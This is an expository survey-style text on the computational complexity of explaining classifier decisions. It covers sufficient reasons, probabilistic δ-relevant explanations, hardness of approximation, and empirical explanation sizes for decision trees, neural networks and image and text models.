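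The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of neurons that output 0 or 1, if their weights are −1, 0 or 1. For example, a network with five hidden neurons and an output neuron becomes a circuit with six majority gates. Deleting these gates leaves only features and their NOT gates, so the circuit's rank-width is at most 192 for any number of features. The theorem then gives a polynomial-time algorithm that also finds smallest sufficient reasons.

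The subset-sum network has two hidden neurons, and deleting them leaves no connections, so its treewidth is at most 2. Explaining its decisions is nevertheless NP-hard. Unless P = NP, any version of the theorem that covers neural networks must therefore limit the size of the weights as well as the shape of the network.

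## Explanations that hold with a stated probability

A sufficient reason must hold for every input that shares its fixed values, even unusual ones, so it can be long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan. An explanation that guarantees approval might need six facts about the applicant, including citizenship, account age and length of employment. But the applicant's income and debt ratio alone might be enough to predict approval for 98% of the applicants who share those values. People can reason about only four or five interacting quantities at once, so the shorter explanation may be more useful despite its exceptions.

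In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) call a set S of features *δ-relevant* for an input if at least a fraction δ of the inputs that agree with it on S have the same class. Equivalently, the class stays the same with probability at least δ when a fair coin sets each feature outside S. A 1-relevant set is a sufficient reason.

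For the decision list and the input e (x = 0, y = 0, z = 1), which is in class 0, the probabilities are:

| Fixed features | Inputs that agree with e | Of these, in class 0 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| x | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| y | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| z | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x, y | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x, z | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| y, z | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x, y, z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 3/4, {z} is enough, and its only exception is 011. A sufficient reason needs y as well.

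### Choosing a set and counting its exceptions

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. Their classifiers are logical circuits, which neural networks can simulate. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, and NP^PP contains the problems solvable in NP with an oracle for such questions.

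The NP part of the difficulty comes from choosing the set, and the PP part from counting its exceptions. One counterexample is enough to reject a set at δ = 1, but at δ = 3/4 more than a quarter of the inputs must be counterexamples. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ. Allowing exceptions can therefore make explanations shorter, but it does not make them easier to find in the worst case.

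The proof starts from the problem of setting some variables of a formula so that most settings of the others make it true. For a AND (r OR s), the right choice is a = 1, which makes the formula true with probability 3/4. An explanation can only keep features at the values they already have, so Wäldchen and colleagues replace a with two features, u and v, which are 0 and 1 in the input. Keeping u stands for a = 0, and keeping v stands for a = 1. When u and v differ, an extra random feature determines whether the output flips, so the output is 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Only the cases with u = v can therefore move the overall probability away from 1/2.

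If the explanation keeps v = 1, then u is also 1 half the time, and the probability is ½ · ¾ + ½ · ½ = 5/8. If it keeps u = 0, the probability is ½ · 0 + ½ · ½ = 1/4. Only the first is above 1/2, so the explanation gives the right value of a. Further steps raise the threshold from 1/2 to δ and ensure that the explanation uses only features like u and v.

### Allowing a margin

Counting is hard only when the probability may lie extremely close to δ. It would rarely matter whether an explanation holds in 95% or 94.9997% of cases, so Wäldchen and colleagues introduce a margin γ. The algorithm must accept a δ-relevant set and reject one that is not (δ − γ)-relevant, but it may accept or reject any set in between.

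Sampling can then replace counting. The algorithm draws 2 ln 3/γ² random settings of the free features, runs the classifier on each, and accepts the set of fixed features if the class stays the same in at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of the runs. It errs with probability at most 1/3. For γ = 0.1 it needs 220 samples, regardless of the number of features, and about 2,800 samples reduce the error probability to one in a million.

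Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is para-coNP-hard in the explanation size k, but with a margin an algorithm can test every set of at most k features by sampling, in roughly n^k time for n features. With 50 features and k = 5, drawing about 3,900 samples for each of the 2.4 million sets keeps the chance of any mistake below 1%. At a million model runs per second, the search takes about two and a half hours, whereas brute force would need more than a year to check a single set of five features.

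When k is not small, choosing the set remains NP-hard even with the margin. Wäldchen and colleagues encode a formula by giving each variable a group of features, say ten, and counting the variable as true only if all ten are 1. Every feature is 1 in the input, so fixing a group makes its variable true. If the group is free, the variable is true with probability only 1/1024. Choosing which groups to fix therefore amounts to choosing which variables are true, and a small relevant set exists exactly when some choice satisfies the formula.

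### When fixing another feature lowers the probability

A δ-relevant set can stop being δ-relevant when a feature is added, unlike a sufficient reason, which always stays sufficient. In the table, {z} has probability 3/4 and {x, z} only 1/2. Fixing x = 0 rules out the input 111, which is in class 0, but not the exception 011.

Deleting features in one pass therefore no longer guarantees a subset-minimal set. Suppose δ = 3/4 and the algorithm tries to delete y first. It keeps y, because {x, z} has probability only 1/2. It then deletes x, keeps z, and returns {y, z}, although {z} alone is enough. A second pass would remove y.

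Repeating the passes until no single feature can be deleted gives a *locally minimal* explanation, a term used in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022). This takes at most about n² checks, but the result may still contain a much smaller explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features and δ = 5/8 where no single feature can be deleted but all three can be deleted together.

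The same pattern is stronger with 20 features. Let a classifier output 0 on the 20 inputs that differ from x in exactly one feature, and 1 on all others, including x. Freeing any one feature lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2. Freeing all 20 gives a probability above 0.9999, because the classifier outputs 0 on only 20 of about a million inputs. At δ = 0.99 the deletion algorithm returns all 20 features, although none is needed.

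In experiments by Izza and colleagues, locally minimal explanations were usually subset-minimal too. However, Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-relevant set for decision trees unless P = NP. A subset-minimal sufficient reason, by contrast, can be found in polynomial time. The hardness proof needs δ to be part of the input, and Arenas and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard for a fixed δ below 1. Finding a minimum set is hard for every fixed δ, and according to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), so is approximating its size.

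The hard part is choosing the features, since counting is easy for trees. With z = 1 fixed, the tree for the running example reaches the class 0 leaf for y = 0 and z = 1 with probability 1/2 and the class 0 leaf for y = 1 and x = 1 with probability 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree for which that choice is easier:

- In trees with a small *split number*, every subtree shares few features with the rest of the tree. The running example has split number 0, since one branch tests only z and the other only x. An algorithm can work from the leaves up and record, for each subtree, each explanation size and each choice among the shared features, the best probability it can reach. With split number c, the work grows by a factor of about 4^c, so finding a minimum δ-relevant set is in FPT with c as the parameter.
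- In *monotone* trees, changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. Each feature of the input then either always helps the decision or always hurts it, so deletion finds a subset-minimal set.

### Few leaves or few rules

The circuit theorem that gave FPT algorithms for sufficient reasons does not cover δ-relevant sets. Its formulas can express that all inputs of some kind have a certain class, but not that three quarters of them do. Ordyniak and colleagues used a direct counting algorithm instead. Finding a minimum δ-relevant set is in FPT with the same parameters as finding a minimum sufficient reason: the number of leaves in the rarer class for decision trees, and the number of rules for decision sets and lists.

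For trees, the algorithm adds up the number of inputs that reach each leaf. For decision sets, it uses inclusion-exclusion, as in the earlier check of whether a decision set is constant, with one term for each combination of rules. Fixing features changes only the values of the terms. Each term is 0 if a fixed value contradicts one of its rules, and otherwise 2 to the power of the number of features that are neither fixed nor mentioned in those rules.

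For a decision list, the algorithm finds how many inputs each rule of the right class decides by counting the inputs covered up to and including that rule, then subtracting those covered by earlier rules. In the running example with z = 1 fixed, the first rule (x = 1 and y = 1) covers one input, the first two rules together also cover one, and the first three cover three. The class 0 rules are the first and the third, which decide 1 and 3 − 1 = 2 inputs. Together they decide three of the four inputs, which again gives 3/4.

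The second idea, as with sufficient reasons, is to treat features of the same type as interchangeable, so that the algorithm only has to decide how many of each type to fix. With probabilities, it must consider intermediate numbers as well as none, one or all. For example, if a rule requires ten features to have their current values, fixing eight of them makes it apply with probability 1/4, and fixing nine makes it apply with probability 1/2. Trying every combination of numbers takes polynomial time for a fixed number of rules, but the exponent grows with the number of types. Removing that dependence takes a further argument about how many features of each type are worth fixing.

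The resulting bound is far from practical. For a tree with three leaves in the rarer class, the factor in front of n is about 2 × 10^23. Ordyniak and colleagues ask whether an algorithm's running time could be exponential in the parameter alone, and whether their results extend to decision diagrams and ensembles.

They also show that, for decision trees, the problem is in XP when the parameter is the explanation size k, since an algorithm can try every set of at most k features and count the exceptions exactly. Arenas and colleagues had already noted that the problem is W[2]-hard for this parameter. So when k is the parameter, finding a small explanation for a decision tree's output is about as hard with exceptions allowed as without.

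### Linear models

For a perceptron, by contrast, choosing features is easy and exact counting is hard. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) start *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* with an example of how much shorter probabilistic explanations can be. One feature has weight 1000, another 999 features have weight 1 each, and the class is 1 if the total is at least 1250. If all features are 1, every sufficient reason needs at least 251 features. Fixing only the heavy feature keeps the class at 1 with probability above 0.999999, because at least 250 of the other 999 features will almost certainly be 1 if they are set by fair coin tosses.

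Each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best k features to fix are the k that contribute most to the decision, and sorting finds them, as for sufficient reasons. Computing the exact probability that the decision holds when these features are fixed is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The size of the smallest δ-relevant set therefore cannot be computed in polynomial time under standard assumptions.

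Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the problem by letting δ vary a little. Their algorithm draws a threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, sorts the features, and uses binary search with sampling to find how many it must fix. A random threshold is unlikely to fall too close to one of the true probabilities for sampling to distinguish them. The algorithm returns a smallest set for the threshold drawn, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is now the probability of failure. It is still slow in practice, and they consider 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already computationally demanding.

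They also prove that every locally minimal explanation of a linear model is subset-minimal, so the failure in the 20-feature example cannot occur.

### Which inputs the probability refers to

All these probabilities depend on how the free features are drawn. Drawing them with fair coins gives the same weight to inputs that resemble x and to inputs that may never occur. Koriche and colleagues use a distribution that favours inputs near x: each feature changes independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), where σ is a number the user chooses. Setting σ = 0 gives a fair coin. At σ = 2 a feature changes with probability about 0.12, and {z} keeps the class of e with probability 0.90 instead of 0.75. An applicant therefore learns little from a stated probability unless the bank also says which other applicants it is considering.

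Another option is to draw the values from recorded data. This makes the probability easy to compute for any model, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proved that finding a subset-minimal explanation of one decision is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The problem becomes easy if the probability is averaged over all the model's decisions, so that one set of features has to serve for every input.

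Adding a feature to the set never lowers the average. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs that share the fixed values are in class 0. Two inputs drawn from this group have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group in two, and because this expression is convex in p, its average over the two parts is at least its value for the whole group. In the running example, fixing x lowers the probability for e from 1/2 to 1/4 but raises the average over all eight inputs from 1/2 to 5/8. Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time on recorded data, for any model that runs in polynomial time. That set shows which features the model relies on in general, but it may be a poor explanation for a particular applicant.

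## Approximating the size of the smallest explanation

When the smallest explanation takes too long to find, one that is two or three times as large might still be useful. An algorithm has *approximation factor* c if it never returns an explanation with more than c times as many features as the smallest one. Returning all d features of the input trivially achieves factor d, except when the empty set explains the decision. For neural networks, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than d. For decision trees, a simple method does much better, provided that the explanation allows no exceptions.

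### A formula with padding

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the size of the smallest δ-relevant set within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. With d = 10,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 3,981. An algorithm that achieved this factor could still return all 10,000 features when the smallest set had only three.

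The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier whose smallest explanation is short if the formula is satisfiable and very long if it is not. Here is an example with 10,000 features, for δ = 0.9 and a margin of γ = 0.1, so that the algorithm may also accept sets that keep the class with probability 0.8:

1. Take a formula with 50 variables. Give each variable a group of nine features, and count the variable as true only if all nine are 1. This uses 450 features.
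2. Add 9,550 padding features.
3. Let the classifier output 1 if the formula is true or if all the padding features are 1.
4. Explain the input in which every feature is 1. The padding puts it in class 1, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, we fix the groups of its true variables, which contain at most 450 features. Each free group is all 1s with probability 1/512, so the other variables are all false with probability at least 1 − 50/512, or about 0.902. When they are, the formula is true, so the set of fixed features is 0.9-relevant.

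If the formula is unsatisfiable, the classifier outputs 1 only when all 9,550 padding features are 1. Leaving one free lowers the probability to at most 1/2, so every acceptable set contains all of them. An algorithm with factor 21 would return at most 9,450 features in the satisfiable case and at least 9,550 in the unsatisfiable case, so it would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

More padding raises the factor, but with this formula it reaches d^0.9 only when d exceeds 450^10, or about 3 × 10^26. That is still polynomial in the size of the formula, because the exponent of 10 depends only on α, so the proof is valid. However, the theorem describes what happens as d grows, so it does not rule out a factor of 3,981 for classifiers with exactly 10,000 features. At that size, the example rules out only a factor of 21, using a formula that a modern solver can handle almost instantly.

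The theorem holds for every δ strictly between 0 and 1 and every margin γ smaller than δ. The problem is still hard with δ = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, when the algorithm may return a set that keeps the class only 1% of the time. A few more padding features are enough to cover this case.

### Explanations without exceptions

The construction does not work when δ = 1, the case of sufficient reasons. A free group very likely contains a 0, but it can still be all 1s, so leaving it free never guarantees that its variable is false.

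A different construction gives the same factor for neural networks. We start with a set of rules over v variables, as in a decision set, and ask whether every input satisfies some rule. We replace each variable with a group of M features and count the variable as true if an odd number of them are 1, so it can take either value as long as one feature in its group is free. We then add a feature z that must be 1 for the classifier to output 1, and explain an input that satisfies a rule and has z = 1.

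If the rules cover every input, {z} is a sufficient reason. Otherwise, every sufficient reason must include z and at least one whole group, so it has at least M + 1 features. With 20 variables and groups of 500, the classifier has 10,001 features, and its smallest sufficient reason has either one feature or at least 501. For any α, making M a large enough power of v makes the ratio between the two sizes exceed d^(1−α). Deciding whether the rules cover every input is coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest sufficient reason within this factor unless P = NP.

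This construction would not work against a program with access to a network verifier, because the program could check {z}. But work on logical formulas shows that a verifier does not help enough in general. An *implicant* of a formula is a set of values for some of its variables that makes it true, whatever values the others take. A shortest implicant is therefore a smallest global abductive explanation for class 1. *On the Complexity and Inapproximability of Shortest Implicant Problems* (Umans, 1999) shows that the trivial approximation algorithms for two versions of the shortest implicant problem are optimal up to lower-order terms.

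The related problem *Shortest Implicant Core*, which Barceló and colleagues used in their hardness proof for neural networks, is closer to explaining a single decision. It asks for the shortest part of a given implicant that still makes an OR of ANDs true. According to *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009), approximating the answer within a factor of n^(1−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any ε > 0, where n is the size of the instance. The proof combines Umans's 1999 proof with a later construction of *dispersers*, which are graphs whose edges are spread out almost as evenly as in a random graph.

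Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, extend this to neural networks, but with the weaker factor d^(1/2−ε). The factor is weaker because the reduction by Barceló and colleagues makes many copies of the variables outside the given implicant. A formula with n variables can then require a network with d ≈ n² features, so a factor of n for the formula is only about √d for the network.

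Because this approximation problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even a program that calls a verifier polynomially many times cannot guarantee a factor of d^(1/2−ε) unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The deletion algorithm makes only d calls, and its explanation can be d − 1 times as long as the smallest one. For 10,000 features, d^(1/2) is 100 and d − 1 is 9,999, so there is a wide gap between the factor this theorem rules out and the one deletion guarantees.

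Padding also makes contrastive explanations hard to approximate. Let a classifier output 1 if a formula with v variables is true or if M padding features are all 1, and start from an input in class 0 whose padding features are all 0. If the formula is satisfiable, at most v changes reverse the decision. Otherwise, reversing it takes M changes. The variables need no groups here, because a contrastive explanation can set each feature to whichever value is needed.

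### Decision trees

The size of a smallest exact sufficient reason is much easier to approximate for decision trees than for neural networks. A smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is a smallest hitting set for at most L sets, one for each leaf of the opposite class. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the feature that hits the most remaining sets, and it finds a sufficient reason at most 1 + ln L times as large as the smallest.

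The deletion algorithm returned n − 1 features for the function x₁ OR (x₂ AND … AND xₙ), but the greedy algorithm picks x₁ first and stops, because every set to hit contains x₁. In the tree of about 6,900 leaves that Audemard and colleagues studied, a typical decision had 54 sets to hit after they discarded the redundant ones, so the greedy answer is at most 4.6 times the minimum.

No polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better in the worst case. Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that approximating set cover, which is equivalent to hitting set, within a factor of (1 − ε) ln L is NP-hard. The reduction from hitting set to decision trees preserves solution sizes, so the limit also applies to trees.

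Allowing exceptions removes this advantage. In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, Alexander Kozachinskiy proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two extreme cases:

- some set of at most d^ε features keeps the class with probability at least 1 − ε;
- every set that keeps the class with probability at least ε has at least d − d^ε features.

This rules out an approximation factor of roughly d^(1−ε), almost the same as for neural networks. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning time 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The algorithms that refuted ETH in October 2026 do not refute this assumption, because they take far longer than quasi-polynomial time.

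Wäldchen and colleagues' proof does not work for trees, because it is easy to check whether a tree outputs 1 on some input, which happens exactly when the tree has a leaf of class 1. Kozachinskiy instead starts from a problem in which a clause is satisfied only if exactly one of its variables is true. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances where all the clauses can be satisfied at once from those where at most half can.

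The tree uses some features to select a clause at random, then reads one feature for each variable of the clause and an extra feature z. It outputs 1 if exactly one of the variables' features is 0, or if they are all 1 and z is 0. The explanation can only fix features at 1, and leaving a feature free corresponds to making its variable true. The tree outputs 1 with probability 3/4 if z and exactly one of the clause's variable features are free, and with probability at most 5/8 otherwise.

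That difference is too small, so the full tree runs many independent copies in sequence and outputs 1 if enough of them do. The probability is then close to 1 if all the clauses can be satisfied and close to 0 if at most half can. Each copy multiplies the number of leaves, so the tree has quasi-polynomial size and the proof needs the stronger assumption. The last step attaches an AND of padding features to every leaf of class 0.

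### Approximation in FPT time

These results concern polynomial-time algorithms. The running time of an FPT algorithm may also include a factor f(k) that grows arbitrarily fast with the explanation size k, and for some W[1]-hard problems this extra time makes a good approximation possible. For example, finding the smallest strongly connected subgraph containing k given vertices of a directed graph is W[1]-hard, but an FPT algorithm finds one at most twice the smallest size.

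For dominating set, the greedy algorithm's approximation factor of about ln n grows with the graph, so the size of its solution is not bounded by any function of k. *The Constant Inapproximability of the Parameterized Dominating Set Problem* (2015) proved that, unless FPT = W[1], no FPT algorithm achieves a constant factor, and no polynomial-time algorithm does so even when the smallest dominating set is guaranteed to be within a bound that grows arbitrarily slowly with the size of the graph.

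In 2017, other researchers ruled out every factor F(k) under Gap-ETH, a stronger version of ETH. That argument no longer stands, because Gap-ETH implies ETH, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms of October 2026 refuted. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set* (2017) had already given a proof that assumes only FPT ≠ W[1]. As *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) states the result, for any computable function F it is W[1]-hard to distinguish graphs with a dominating set of size k from graphs in which every dominating set has at least F(k)·k vertices.

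The proof reduces from the clique problem. It uses error-correcting codes, which encode different messages as strings that differ in many places, so a wrong choice of vertices violates many conditions instead of one. This creates the gap that an ordinary reduction lacks.

The result also applies to explanations if the reductions preserve solution sizes. The reduction that Ordyniak and colleagues use for decision trees does, so the whole gap carries over. The same is true of contrastive explanations for decision sets, decision lists and networks with one hidden layer, where the sets of features to flip are again hitting sets.

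Contrastive explanations of tree ensembles are even harder to approximate. If the graph has no clique of size k, the ensemble that encodes clique is constant, so the all-zero input has no contrastive explanation of any size. An algorithm that finds an explanation of at most F(k) features whenever one of size k exists would therefore decide clique.

Sufficient reasons for the other models are even harder to approximate, because the problem is already hard when the minimum size k is 0 or 1. The odd-number construction shows this for k = 1 when its groups have M = F(1) features. Since M is constant, a rule with three conditions becomes at most 2^(3(M−1)) rules, and the classifier remains a decision set of polynomial size. An algorithm that always returned a sufficient reason with at most F(k) features would return at most M features if the rules cover every input and at least M + 1 otherwise.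 With k = 1, its running time f(k)·N^c is polynomial, so P would equal NP. The same substitution works inside the small trees of an ensemble, with k = 0.

The table shows whether an FPT algorithm can limit the size of its explanation to some function of k:

| Model | Contrastive explanation | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | yes, finds the smallest in polynomial time | no, unless FPT = W[1] |
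| Decision set or list | no, unless FPT = W[1] | no, unless P = NP |
| Ensemble of decision trees | no, unless FPT = W[1] | no, unless P = NP |
| Neural network | no, unless FPT = W[1] | no, unless P = NP |

δ-relevant sets are missing from the table because the padding constructions do not answer the question for them. Their short explanations grow with the formula, so k is not small.

According to the 2017 paper on dominating set, nobody had ruled out a slower algorithm that finds nearly optimal solutions in time n^(k/2). At the time, however, no known algorithm achieved any factor F(k) even in time n^(k−0.1), which is barely faster than trying all sets of k vertices.

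### How artificial the hard cases are

One objection is that nobody trains classifiers like these. In the padding example, 9,550 of the 10,000 features matter only when they are all 1, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, changing any one of them changes the input's class.

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their work "is a worst-case analysis" and does not make the task impossible in practice, since people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. They conclude that going beyond heuristics requires further restrictions on the problem. In a companion paper, they present a heuristic for neural networks that found small relevant sets in image classifiers. Bassan and colleagues likewise say that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics. They train networks to output a short explanation with each prediction.

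Izza and colleagues considered smallest δ-relevant sets unrealistic to compute for general classifiers, so they studied particular families of classifiers and subset-minimal or locally minimal sets. Arenas and colleagues encoded the search for probabilistic explanations of decision trees as logical formulas and showed that SAT solvers could handle practical instances.

The objection is fair for ordinary models, but the padding is somewhat realistic. A network with a planted backdoor outputs a chosen class whenever a fixed pattern of pixels appears and otherwise behaves normally, so it also computes an OR of some function and a long AND. The theorems therefore matter most to someone who wants a guarantee that holds for any model, including one that somebody has tampered with.

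Even without a general guarantee, a program can sometimes prove that a particular explanation is nearly as short as possible. Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, so if a program finds nine contrastive explanations, no two of which share a feature, every sufficient reason has at least nine features. If deletion has returned a sufficient reason with 12 features, it is at most a third longer than the smallest.

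## How small explanations are in practice

For trained models, measured explanations range from a few features to about a tenth of an image's pixels. An explanation can be short because the model's decision depends on little information, or because the explanation only has to hold for a few other inputs. Sizes are therefore comparable only between explanations with the same guarantee.

A sufficient reason has the strongest guarantee, since the class must stay the same for every value of the other features. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lets the other features vary only within a distance ε of their original values. Every sufficient reason also passes this weaker test, so the smallest explanation is never larger and may be smaller. With ε = 0 even the empty set passes, so explanation sizes measured this way mean little without the value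 of ε.

Other methods test far fewer inputs. The program Anchors estimates from samples how often the class stays the same. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) tests a single altered input for each set of features. It replaces every feature outside the set with a fixed *filler*, such as the feature's average value in the data, and checks whether the model's score still reaches a threshold. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applies the same test to photographs.

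The table also includes decision-tree results from *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) and results from works introduced in earlier sections. Adult is a census dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income, Spambase describes emails, and HELOC describes loan applicants. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet larger ones in a thousand. "Smallest" marks the result of an exact search. All sizes are averages or medians over many decisions.

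| Model | Data | Features | Size found | Holds for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Adult | 2,975 yes-or-no tests | 16, smallest | every input | Audemard and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Digits 4 and 9 | 268 yes-or-no tests | 22, smallest | every input | Audemard and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Adult | 12 | 5.1, subset-minimal | every input | Izza and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes | Adult | 13 | 6.8, subset-minimal | every input | Izza and colleagues |
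| Naive Bayes | Mushroom | 23 | 10.7, subset-minimal | every input | Izza and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Spambase | 57 | 7.4, smallest | every input | Izza and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Spambase | 57 | 2.4, smallest | at least 90% of inputs | Izza and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Spambase | 57 | 6.3, from Anchors | sampled inputs | Izza and colleagues |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | Hepatitis | 19 | 9.4, smallest | every input | Ignatiev and colleagues |
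| Additive neural network | HELOC | 23 | 5.6, smallest | a small region around x | Bassan and colleagues |
| Convolutional networks | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | under 51 | one filler, 99% confidence | Carter and colleagues |
| Inception v3 network | ImageNet | 89,401 pixels | about 8,200 | one filler, 90% confidence | Carter and colleagues |
| Recurrent network | Beer reviews | words of the review | 3.9% of the words | one filler, fixed score | Carter and colleagues |

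### Tabular models

The three results for Adult differ mainly because of what counts as a feature. In the trees that Audemard and colleagues studied, every test, such as "is age above 37?", is a separate feature, so an explanation with 16 features uses about 0.5% of them. Izza and colleagues count age as one feature, and their explanations contain roughly half of the features. So a percentage can be tiny just because the model splits each measurement into many tests.

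Some decisions need much longer explanations than is typical. In a tree that classifies advertisements, the smallest sufficient reason has a median size of 20 tests out of about 265, but one decision needs 99. An exact search found this minimum, so no algorithm could find a shorter explanation without weakening the guarantee.

Contrastive explanations are much shorter. Across the 12 datasets that Audemard and colleagues report in detail, the median size of a subset-minimal contrastive explanation is between two and four tests, and the longest has 16. A single change is often enough to flip the decision, since the median decision has between 3 and 16 necessary features, depending on the dataset. Some of these changes are impossible, however, such as making "age above 30" false while "age above 40" stays true.

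How much an explanation shrinks when it may have exceptions depends heavily on the data. Izza and colleagues computed the smallest sets for trees on seven datasets:

| Dataset | Every input | At least 95% of inputs | At least 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
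| Soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Letter recognition | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Allowing 10% exceptions removes two thirds of the features from explanations for Spambase, but only half a feature on average for letter recognition. This may be because the letter data has 26 classes, so changing one more feature is more likely to lead to a different class. Explanations for naive Bayes classifiers can also get much shorter. On Mushroom, they fell from 10.7 features to 3.6 when they had to hold for only 90% of inputs and the algorithm aimed for at most four features.

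Their 2021 definition avoids the problem that fixing one more feature can make the predicted class less likely. It limits the probability that a random input both matches the explanation and belongs to another class. Fixing another feature never raises this probability, so the deletion algorithm again finds a subset-minimal set. But the definition accepts some poor explanations. With binary features, any five fixed values match only 1/32 of all inputs (about 3.1%), so any five features pass a limit of 5%, even if nearly all matching inputs belong to another class.

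On a dataset of network connections with 41 features, the average explanation shrank from 11.4 features to 4.4 with a limit of 1%, and to 2.8 with a limit of 5%. The share of matching inputs with the right class fell from 100% to 53.7% and 38.7%. On a thyroid dataset with 21 features, the average size at the 5% limit was 0.1. Almost every input there gets the same class, so the empty set usually counts as an explanation, even though it gives a patient no information about their own case.

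Sampling can go wrong in the opposite direction. For the same Spambase tree, Izza and colleagues ran Anchors with a target of 95%. When it drew samples that resembled the data, its explanations had 6.3 features on average and held for 63% of all possible inputs. When it drew samples uniformly from the possible inputs, they had 28 features and still held for only 65%. The smallest sets that reach 95% have 3.7 features on average.

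### Images and text

Carter and colleagues search for a small set by *backward selection*. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with all pixels visible.
2. Replace the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least with the filler, and repeat until no pixel is left.
3. Starting from the filler image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

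Step 2 continues to the end because confidence can drop below the threshold and later recover. For one handwritten 9, stopping at the first drop would have given a larger set than necessary. As with δ-relevant sets, the resulting set is only guaranteed to be locally minimal.

Carter and colleagues found that all three kinds of network they tested on CIFAR-10 needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average to be 99% confident. For ImageNet, the researchers removed many pixels at a time, which can leave more pixels in the final set than removing them one by one. Inception v3 needed 9.14% of the image on average to be 90% confident.

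For text, Carter and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict how a beer reviewer rated the aroma, appearance and palate. The median sufficient set contained 3.9% of the words for aroma (about eight words in a 200-word review), 2.6% for appearance and 2.4% for palate, and the longest contained 17.3%. For some reviews with a bad aroma score, the single word "vomit" was enough. When they instead ranked the words by other common importance scores and added them until the prediction held, the median for aroma rose to between 5.1% and 7.7%, and one set contained 89.7% of the review.

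Each of these networks read up to 500 words and predicted one number. Answering a question about several retrieved documents is a very different task, so these percentages don't indicate how many words, sentences or passages a large language model needs for it. The percentages also depend on the unit, because one decisive word may be 0.5% of a review while the sentence around it is 10%.

### How the filler changes the size

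In the running example, the input e keeps its class with only z fixed if the filler is 0, and with no features fixed if the filler is 1, because 111 is also in class 0. The smallest sufficient reason for e has two features. The same decision therefore has an explanation of size zero, one or two, depending on the filler and the type of explanation.

If only the class has to stay the same, a sufficient reason also works for any possible filler, because it preserves the class whatever values the other features take. The smallest set for one filler is therefore never larger than the smallest sufficient reason. The sets that Carter and colleagues report must also preserve high confidence, which can make them larger.

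A filler that pushes the model towards the original decision shortens the explanation, and one that pushes it away lengthens it. Carter and colleagues therefore looked for a neutral filler. They replaced 10,000 randomly chosen words, one at a time, with either the average of all word vectors or a random word from the data. Both replacements barely changed the prediction on average, and the changes had similar standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.018. Replacing words with a vector of zeros or a padding symbol, or deleting them, changed the predictions more. They chose the average vector. Their method returns no explanation if a text made only of filler already reaches the threshold.

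Filling in the missing pixels at random avoids depending on a single fill value. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) draws them from a normal distribution fitted to the training images. It defines the *distortion* of a set of kept pixels as half the expected squared change in the model's score. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 when the class changes and 0 otherwise, so a set that preserves the class with probability 0.9 has a distortion of 0.05.

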